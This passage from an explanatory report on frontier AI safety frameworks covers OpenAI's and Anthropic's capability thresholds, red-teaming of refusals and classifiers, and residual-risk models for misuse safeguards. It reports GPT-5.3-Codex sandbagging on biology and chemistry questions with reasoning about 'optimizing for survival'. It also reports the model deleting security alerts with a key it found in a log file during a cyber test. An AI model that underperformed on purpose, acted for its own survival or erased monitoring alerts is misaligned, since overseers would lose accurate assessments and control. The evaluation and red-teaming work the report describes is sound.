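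OpenAI also changed which capabilities it tracked. Each had to present a risk that was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories met these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024, and Critical capability if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research, along with a model's ability to replicate itself or undermine its safeguards.

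OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it didn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would continue to restrict political uses of its products and investigate influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi found this argument unconvincing because the need for a wider response doesn't remove OpenAI's own responsibility. His objection is strongest for persuasion at the old critical level, which OpenAI had described as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. OpenAI brought back part of the subject in May 2026 by including harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

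The revision replaced the scorecard with two reports. One, the Capabilities Report, covers what the model can do. For each automated test, staff decide in advance what result would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold.

The Safeguards Report covers what OpenAI will do about a capability that has reached a threshold. It contains:

- the ways in which the model could cause severe harm in the planned deployment, with the safeguards for each
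- evidence of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limitations in the information

OpenAI gives examples of the evidence it might use. To test refusals, it could measure how much effort expert attackers need to defeat them, or offer rewards to members of the public who succeed. To test monitoring, it could measure how many dangerous conversations the monitors miss and how quickly staff respond. It could also have testers try to open several accounts without detection. Most of these tests involve someone trying to defeat the safeguard, so they are much more informative than asking the original questions again.

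The Safety Advisory Group uses both reports to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also considers the risk from models already available elsewhere.

### One model under both versions

A model that can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen would be rated high under both OpenAI's 2023 rules and its 2025 rules. Both would require OpenAI to protect the model from theft and apply safeguards before releasing it.

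Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI might train the model to refuse and then repeat its tests. If the model then refused nearly every question, it would probably score low, and OpenAI could release it. But an expert tester might defeat the refusals after 40 hours of work. If OpenAI included that result, the score could return to high and OpenAI would have to hold the model back, though it could release the same model if nobody had spent 40 hours trying. Either way, the score would not measure whether monitors would have caught a real student long before the fortieth hour.

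Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI would have to consider the persistent student directly. Staff would estimate how long the refusals would last, whether monitors would notice the attempts, and whether the student could come back after a ban. They would set how effective each safeguard had to be and test whether it met that standard. The advisers would then decide whether the safeguards together were good enough, and two groups of advisers with the same evidence could reasonably disagree.

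| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that the model is dangerous | High score before mitigation | Capabilities Report finds High capability |
| Evidence about safeguards | The same tests on the protected model | Separate tests of each safeguard |
| Condition for release | Medium or below after mitigation | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development of a Critical model | Allowed if safeguards bring it down to high | Halted until OpenAI specifies safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |

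The new rules are stricter about developing Critical models, but OpenAI also narrowed what counts as Critical. In 2023, a model that could help anyone make a known biological weapon counted as Critical. The 2025 definition leaves out that condition, so OpenAI could treat the same model as High and continue developing it with stronger security. The cybersecurity threshold now refers to flaws in many well-defended, critical systems instead of "all software projects", which makes it easier to reach in one respect. Zvi had asked for a similar change.

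### Is "sufficiently" clear enough?

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a stronger standard for judging safeguards. The company wanted to plan for models that it expected would soon be dangerous enough to need safeguards. It was also releasing models more often, which made it harder to do a slow expert study of each one. Automated tests could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check that the tests were measuring the right things.

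The main objection is that "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better" and more sensibly structured. But it argued that the sections on safeguards barely specified how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In the student example, OpenAI could decide that refusals must last 40 hours, or 400, and comply with the framework either way.

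The 2023 rule was also less precise than it looked. Medium meant "meaningfully improved assistance" for experts, and people can disagree about what is meaningful. But anyone who saw the scorecard would have known if OpenAI had broken the rule by releasing a model that scored high after mitigation, whereas it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to reduce a risk sufficiently.

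The 2025 approach is still better for assessing residual risk, because it tests safeguards against people who are trying to defeat them. OpenAI could make the approach a firmer commitment by publishing how effective each safeguard must be before it tests a model. Under the framework, OpenAI promises to publish some information about the safeguards on models beyond the High threshold, but it can summarise or redact this information, and readers may not see it until the company has made its decision.

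### Plans for another version

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 18 August 2026, it announced a rewrite, partly because of Astra's cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, also cited a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that had involved OpenAI's systems.

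According to Constantin, OpenAI considered the framework, most of which dated from 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased, and OpenAI had not been monitoring it because the company had underestimated what the model could do. This exposed a weakness in both versions. They make the strongest safeguards depend on an assessment of the model's capabilities, so if that assessment is too low, the safeguards may not be in place when needed.

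The rewrite was not ready on 1 September, when OpenAI used the existing framework to designate Astra its first Critical model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned that the company was working on a framework for its new training practices, but it is unclear whether this is the promised rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by 18 November 2026, when it described the safety reviews it had introduced since the incident.

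## 2025: Dangerous capabilities that could not be ruled out

Rules that tie safeguards to capability thresholds are easy to apply when tests put a model clearly above or below the threshold. In 2025, the most capable models did well enough on tests that Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer be confident the models were harmless, but neither company could show that they were dangerous. Both companies began to treat such models as if they had reached the threshold, and applied the safeguards before determining whether they had.

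### How developers assess inherent risk

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes how it tried to get the most dangerous performance it could out of the model. It used a helpful-only version where possible, let the model reason at length, and gave it search tools and biology software. When the model failed a task, staff investigated why and rewrote the prompt. Developers call this work elicitation. Without it, a low score might only mean that the testers had used the model badly.

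The helpful-only version of a model isn't always the most capable one. On one long virology task, the finished version of Claude Opus 4 scored higher than the helpful-only version, so a developer that tests only one of them may underestimate the risk.

The cheapest tests are benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer can mark. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined the biological tests of eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some benchmarks cover textbook facts, while others, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, cover practical laboratory problems whose solutions are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on that test's questions about their own specialities.

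Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days testing Claude Opus 4 in long conversations about weapons development. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this format allowed them to follow up on any worrying answers. Anthropic also gave the model multi-step virology tasks to complete by itself.

Uplift trials measure the risk most directly, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, but they are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention one for Llama 3, an older Meta model.

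### Ruling a capability in or out

Anthropic uses rule-out tests to establish that a model is below a threshold. If the model fails tasks that any dangerous model could manage, the company can be fairly confident that it lacks the capability, just as someone who can't follow a chemistry textbook is very unlikely to make a nerve agent. Passing these tasks doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since most people who can follow a chemistry textbook couldn't make a nerve agent. Rule-in tests aim to establish that the model has crossed the threshold, which takes consistent success on much harder tasks and usually an uplift trial.

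Most of Anthropic's tests were meant to rule out dangerous capabilities, and they worked well until models began to pass them. Ho and Berg found that AI systems had overtaken experts on most public biology benchmarks, after mostly trailing them in early 2023. Even Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. When a model passes such a test, the developer loses a reason for reassurance but doesn't learn much about the danger. It then needs a harder test or a new trial, which may take longer than the developer wants to wait before a launch.

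Under Anthropic's policy, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. The company therefore could not omit the protections just because it was uncertain about the model's capabilities.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain or use CBRN weapons. Its tests of whether Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold gave mixed results.

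| Test | Anthropic's benchmark for concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8 or less; significant extra risk at 5 or more | 2.53 |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second virology task | Same as above | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the average, like earlier models |
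| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while another also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. Deloitte's graders gave the internet group an average of 25% and the Claude group 63%. The ratio of the two averages was within Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk, but the company considered it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. The groups were small and Anthropic gave both averages a margin of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could easily have been over the limit. However, every participant made critical errors, and producing a plan is much easier than producing a weapon.

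Ho and Berg found the trial hard to interpret. A ratio of 5 would have required the Claude group to score 125%, and Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme or explain whether scores could exceed 100%. Some secrecy makes sense for a test about biological weapons, but an attacker would learn very little from the range of possible scores.

Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous launch to prepare these protections for its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice running them.

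The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. It was less concerned about the model revealing isolated facts, because making a weapon takes long and repeated help. Slower monitoring systems look for attacks that the classifiers miss. Outside researchers can earn rewards for finding jailbreaks, and vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate work.

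To protect the weights from theft, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data can leave its systems. The weights are very large files, so these limits would give staff more time to notice a thief copying them.

Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. Ho and Berg thought the decision to apply them was largely justified, although they did not think the existing tests were strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. These judgements are compatible because the tests made the danger plausible, and the protections would be much easier to reverse than an attack.

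### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. It treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

The helpful-only version scored higher than any previous OpenAI model on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but still below the median expert. SecureBio gave the model ten very hard biology questions that depended on finding particular publications. It answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. SecureBio's testers thought this ability to find and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

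Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, which would mainly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for someone with some experience.

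OpenAI's decision rested partly on the model's predecessors, which it described as already "on the cusp" of High. If the company compared each new model only with the last one, it could cross the threshold through a series of increases that each looked small. This is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't establish which model should get the stronger safeguards first. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review from AI Lab Watch, found that the model performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI had placed o3 below High. The Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping from OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds to specific tests, so outsiders could hardly have predicted either company's decision.

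Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included training the model to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, praised the precautionary classification as an example for other developers. AI Lab Watch criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had put in place the security controls its framework required for a High model.

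OpenAI gave the same classification to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, and later to other models in the series. The precaution it had first taken for one product became its normal treatment for leading models.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The same thing happened with cybersecurity a few months later. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, but expected models to cross the threshold soon. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

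OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that they all required three skills: finding valuable flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. The company had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It succeeded in 90% of attempts to exploit known types of flaw in web applications, compared with 87% for its predecessor. It also completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, up from its predecessor's eight.

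OpenAI considered these passes necessary for High capability but not sufficient. Its simulated networks were less well defended than the targets that matter most, and had less of the clutter that builds up in real networks. Irregular, a security company, separately tested whether the model could plan and carry out a set of multi-stage attacks, and the model completed none of them.

One exercise was particularly hard to interpret. The model had to take over a machine without setting off too many alerts. It set off too many, but then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. After OpenAI closed this loophole, the model failed the exercise. The recorded result was a failure, even though finding the loophole took skills that a real attacker would want.

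The public could easily mistake a precautionary classification for a finding that a model has a dangerous capability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model that "hits" High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as stealing passwords, while still helping with most security work. Automated monitors look for suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says these monitors can also redirect high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable of cyberattacks. The company counts violations against each account, and people who often use the most sensitive functions must verify their identity.

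### Attacking gpt-oss before release

Anthropic and OpenAI could respond to doubt about dangerous capabilities with classifiers and account checks because they ran these models themselves. OpenAI didn't have that option with gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025. Attackers could train away its refusals, so before the release OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could and tested that version.

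Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities.

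They then trained it for particular kinds of harm. For biology, the model practised with a web browser on specialist questions, and on laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 hacking puzzles with a browser and a command line. The researchers compared the results with those of o3 and three open-weight models from other companies.

The training greatly raised scores on some biology tests. On questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks, and about the same as o3 on SecureBio's.

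The cybersecurity training barely helped. Without hints, the model completed none of the simulated network attacks, often because it managed its time badly or abandoned a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but an attacker who tried it on a live network would be much more likely to be noticed.

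The study also provided some evidence about filtering. OpenAI had removed hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and used roughly half as much data from several other biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without this halving. Halving the data is much milder than removing it, but the result is another reason not to rely on filtering alone.

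According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so the release would add little to what attackers could do. Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on this comparison alone, because successive releases could each add a little capability until open models became dangerous.

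The study was a much better test of an open-weight model than the refusal rates other developers had reported for their own releases. But it may not have found the worst case, because the researchers used fairly small datasets and simple supporting software, and didn't retrain the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it looks, because only weeks earlier OpenAI had described the models before ChatGPT agent, presumably including o3, as close to High in biology. A retrained gpt-oss that was nearly as capable as o3 left little safety margin for a release that OpenAI could not reverse. The case for release was much stronger in cybersecurity, where o3 was well below High.

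### From test scores to laboratory work

A high score can overstate what a model can do, for example because a model with a browser may look up the answers. OpenAI once reported that o3 scored 43% on its questions about faulty laboratory procedures, just above the median expert's 42%. When the company did more to prevent the model from finding the answers online, the score fell below the median expert's.

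Even an accurate test score may not mean that a model can give practical help. Laboratory work depends on physical skills that people learn by doing, such as handling cells without contaminating them, and a written test can't measure these. Ho and Berg named this as one of the main reasons for scepticism about AI and biological weapons, along with an attacker's need for a well-equipped laboratory. They thought that sceptics may overstate the problem of physical skills, but that only trials in a real laboratory could properly address it.

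*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reported such a trial in February 2026 and described it as the largest public one of its kind. The researchers registered their plans in advance, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models, and had independent judges assess the results. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

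This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It also makes high benchmark scores less alarming, because models had already beaten experts on several tests of laboratory knowledge by then. Anthropic's planning trial had found a large benefit, but it measured written plans, and many people who can write a good plan will still fail to carry it out in the laboratory.

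The trial can't rule out a smaller effect. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, and a rough calculation suggests that a real doubling of the success rate could have produced this result by chance. The setting also differs from a real attack. Ho and Berg had pointed out that laboratory trials can overestimate uplift by providing equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or underestimate it because volunteers have less time and motivation than a committed attacker. The result applies only to the models the novices used, and developers have released stronger ones since.

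The trial does not show that the decisions of 2025 were mistaken. Anthropic and OpenAI had to make them without its results, and both had said they were acting because they were uncertain. The trial does give developers a reason to run more like it, because another benchmark that models quickly pass would leave them with the same uncertainty.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A low score can be misleading too, because better prompts might have raised it or because something went wrong during the test. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the model began giving quick answers instead of carrying out long searches, and its scores on two benchmarks fell below o3's. Refusals can also lower a score, so OpenAI counts them as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

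A harder problem is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment, though nobody had given it that goal in the test. Apollo found low rates of deceptive behaviour overall, but even occasional sandbagging is a problem if it affects the tests that determine a model's safeguards.

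A model might also recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. Tests can be easy to recognise because they are tidier than real life. The lack of clutter in OpenAI's simulated networks, for example, makes an attack easier to plan, but a model could also take it as a sign that the network isn't real.

Both problems mainly affect attempts to rule a capability out, because a model that fails a dangerous task may not have been trying. Success shows that the model can do the task, whatever it inferred about the test. Developers can partly address this by training the model on the task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, since rewarding success should make it harder for the model to hold back. Testers can also read the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, but this may become less reliable, since Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex often mixed non-English words into its reasoning.

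Sandbagging would have made little difference to OpenAI's decision on cybersecurity, because the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High anyway. It could have mattered more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI ruled out High capability because the model performed about as well as its predecessor on one test and slightly worse on another. Apollo did not report sandbagging on those tests, but if the model had deliberately underperformed on them, OpenAI would have released it without safeguards the model needed.

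## 2025–2026: Estimating the risk that remains after safeguards

Once a developer decides to treat a model as dangerous, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards. By 2025, developers had many ways to test safeguards, but the results were hard to use in deciding whether to release a model. If expert testers need 40 hours to defeat a model's refusals, the developer still has to estimate how many real attackers would keep trying for that long and how much harm they would then do.

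A plan for getting from tests to a decision came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* has five steps. In outline, the developer:

1. states who the safeguards must stop, and from doing what
2. describes the safeguards
3. tests them
4. plans how to keep assessing them after release
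5. argues that the evidence is good enough

Researchers from the Institute and other organisations then worked through these steps for an imaginary company. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows the company from its first tests to a numerical estimate of residual risk.

### Who the safeguards have to stop

The imaginary company wants to stop novices from misusing the model. Novices are people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A project counts as a misuse attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The company's main claim is that the expected harm from the model stays below a set limit with safeguards in place. How a developer should choose that limit is a separate problem.

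These details matter because a safeguard that takes a month to defeat might deter someone working alone but would barely hinder a government laboratory. The company therefore also has to argue that the model could push the risk above the limit only by helping novices.

Specialists then write harmful requests for the tests, covering each stage of the route to harm in about the proportions that a real attacker would need. The staff who build the safeguards don't see these requests, because they might otherwise tune the safeguards to them. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the company can replace them with milder ones, but it then has to show that its safeguards treat the substitutes just as strictly.

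If there are many routes to a harm, no set of test requests will cover them all. For malicious software, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that closely resemble legitimate programming. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with more obviously harmful tasks either.

### Testing each layer and the whole

The Frontier Model Forum describes tests of single safeguards and of the complete system. Testing a safeguard by itself helps staff find a weakness early and fix it. For a classifier, two useful measures are recall, the share of dangerous exchanges it catches, and precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are dangerous.

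A classifier can have high recall but low precision. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is below 1%, because it has flagged almost 10,000 harmless conversations. If the developer makes the classifier less sensitive to flag fewer harmless conversations, it will probably miss more of the dangerous ones.

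Tests of the whole system can expose problems that arise only when safeguards interact. The Forum notes that a company's own testers know the system well but may share the company's blind spots, while outside firms bring experience from testing other companies' models. The results also depend on test conditions, such as how quickly testers can send requests and how much they earn for succeeding. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that any error is more likely to overstate the risk.

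Clymer and colleagues pay close attention to the testers' motives. Their imaginary company hires contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, and also offers rewards to the public. Contractors earn a bonus for success, and the company drops those who do much worse than the rest. Contractors own no shares in the company, because a successful attack would delay a launch that shareholders could profit from. They can also attempt the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs specific answers in a specific order.

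Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. For each tester, the company plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The plot is more useful than a refusal rate, which doesn't measure how long a persistent attacker would need.

Some safeguards need separate tests. The company tells its testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their results, because if it banned them, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts account for illegal methods that the team can't try.

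Quick repairs are also hard to test. The company retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. A tester who finds a method that works could use it on every request in one sitting, but a novice working on a long project might benefit from only three answers that day before the company blocks the method the next morning. To account for this difference, the company also updates the safeguards after every three successful requests during the tests.

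### From effort to harm

The tests measure how much time an attacker would lose to the safeguards. To convert this into harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, a calculation with three main parts:

Expected harm a year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average harm from a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success. It combines *p*(*t*), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time *t* on it, with *f*(*t*), which describes how long attackers are willing to continue.

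The company calculates the expected harm without the model, with the model but no safeguards, and with both the model and its safeguards. The uplift from the model with safeguards is its expected harm minus the expected harm without the model. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the harm, the attackers' patience and the chance of success without the model. They use capability tests to estimate the chance of success with the model but no safeguards.

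The safeguard tests come in at the last stage, as a delay. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can use three a day. With an unprotected model, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another 40 days, the novice's chance of success on day 60 is what it would have been on day 20. In symbols, if *r* is the number of requests, *Q* the number made per day and *E*(*r*) the time spent on evasion:

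*p*(with safeguards) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(without safeguards) at time *r*/*Q*

Safeguards reduce the risk in this calculation because many people will give up before day 60. The formula can even give a negative uplift, if novices waste so much time on the safeguards that they would have done better with no model. A cautious developer would treat a negative result as zero, because real attackers can stop using the model and go back to their textbooks.

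Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays the same whether or not the company releases the model. A famous and capable model might tempt people who would not otherwise have tried, so the developer would have to choose a high number to be safe. Another assumption is that attempts are independent, although one attacker may publish a method that helps all the others. The calculation also relies on the model behaving the same way in tests as after release.

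The company reruns the calculation after release, because far more people will then be looking for weaknesses. It promises that, within a month of finding that the risk is heading above the limit, it will repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether fixing it within a month is fast enough. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. The company could take up to two months to notice the problem and still have a month to fix it. A month is fast enough for slow projects but would be far too long for an attack that someone could complete in a few days, a problem that Clymer and colleagues leave open.

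### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows how much a conclusion can depend on what the tests measured. All the figures in this example are invented. It treats safeguards as something an attacker either defeats or doesn't, instead of as a delay:

Extra harmful events a year = *A* × *b* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

- *A* is the number of attempts a year.
- *b* is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the model's full assistance.
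- *p*₁ is the chance of success with that assistance.
- *p*₀ is the chance of success without it.

Suppose there are 40 attempts a year, and the model's help raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. Without safeguards, every attacker gets full assistance, so *b* is 100%. The inherent risk is 40 × 1 × 0.02, or 0.8 extra harmful events a year, on top of the 0.4 that would happen without the model.

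The developer now adds safeguards and runs 60 independent tests, and no attack gets through. If attackers could get through 5% of the time, all 60 tests would still fail about one time in twenty, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that *b* is no more than about 5%. On that basis, the residual risk is at most 40 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.04 extra events a year, or one every 25 years.

But each test was a single try, and a real attacker can try again. If an attacker makes ten independent tries, each with a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 40%, which raises the upper limit on the residual risk to 0.32.

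| Situation | Share who get full assistance | Extra harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | 0.8 |
| Safeguards, one try each | At most about 5% | At most 0.04 |
| Safeguards, ten independent tries each | At most about 40% | At most 0.32 |
| Someone publishes a method that always works | 100% | 0.8 |

The same 60 tests support both of the middle rows. To bring the limit for persistent attackers back down to 0.04, the developer would need about 585 tests without a breach. It could also reduce the number of tries, for example by banning people after two suspicious requests and making new accounts hard to get.

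Independence is hard to achieve in the tests. If one tester tries 60 variations of the same idea, the results may provide little more evidence than a single test. Attackers' attempts are also only roughly independent. Some attackers learn from each failure, so their tenth try is better than their first, while others have only one idea and gain nothing by repeating it. The imaginary company's tests avoid some of this difficulty because they measure how long testers need to get past the safeguards instead of counting single tries.

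The formula also leaves out people who get partial help and people who attempt an attack only because the model exists. If an unprotected model increased the number of attempts from 40 to 60, harmful events would rise from 0.4 to 1.8 a year, an increase of 1.4 rather than 0.8.

### When two layers are better than one

Developers usually combine safeguards, but multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives the correct combined rate only if the failures are independent. For example, if a model's refusals miss 10% of dangerous requests and a classifier independently misses 10%, the two together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%.

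Suppose attackers send 1,000 dangerous requests, and 100 get past the model's refusals. Suppose also that a classifier, tested separately on all 1,000, misses 100. If the classifier is just as good at catching the requests that got past the refusals as any others, it misses ten of them, and 1% of the original requests succeed. If it is worse at catching those requests and misses 50, 5% succeed. If it misses all 100, 10% succeed and the classifier has added nothing. The separate test would give the classifier the same score in all three cases.

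Two safeguards are likely to miss the same attacks when they depend on similar evidence, especially if the company trained both on the same examples. An identity check uses different evidence, so it may stop an attacker whose wording gets past both. Even then, some attackers will be good at evading every kind of safeguard, and those who get past one will be more skilled on average than those who don't.

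A developer can measure the overlap by testing the second layer on the requests that got past the first. It needs to know the chance that the second layer fails given that the first has failed. In the invented example, with one try per attacker, raising the combined failure rate from 1% to 10% raises the number of extra harmful events from 0.008 to 0.08 a year.

### Putting a price on cyberattacks

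Cybercrime is common enough to provide some data for the rest of the calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Its procedure, taken from the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), starts with the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI and then estimates how AI changes it.

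For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the starting estimate was as follows.

| Factor | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million |
| **Expected loss each year** | **$102 million** |

Murray and colleagues got the 6.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack, such as getting into a network, gaining control of more of it and encrypting the files. They multiplied because the criminals have to complete every step. They estimated each chance on the condition that the previous step succeeded, which deals with the overlap problem from the two-layer example. As a check, they calculated that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs, and judged this plausible.

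Murray and colleagues next estimated how AI would change each factor, using two sets of hacking tasks to represent different levels of AI capability. For the ransomware scenario, they invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated, for example, how many groups would attack if an AI system could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers, and then estimated again. A computer drew thousands of random values from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses.

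This took so much of the experts' time that Murray and colleagues used a language model for the other eight scenarios, prompting it to answer as five different specialists. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise for amateur phishing. They fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. At least part of the fall came from the method, because the model's ranges were narrower than those in the starting estimates, which lowered the average even where the model predicted little real change.

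Both human experts and the language model made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of each other on average. But the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The experts also predicted much larger increases in total loss, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates for the eight scenarios without human input may therefore understate the risk.

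All these results describe inherent risk, because Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. They thought this reasonable while determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on leading models. To account for better safeguards, they suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. A developer should apply this factor only to the increase caused by AI, as in the worked example, because criminals who can't use the model will still carry out the $102 million worth of attacks they could manage without it.

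### The dispute over numbers

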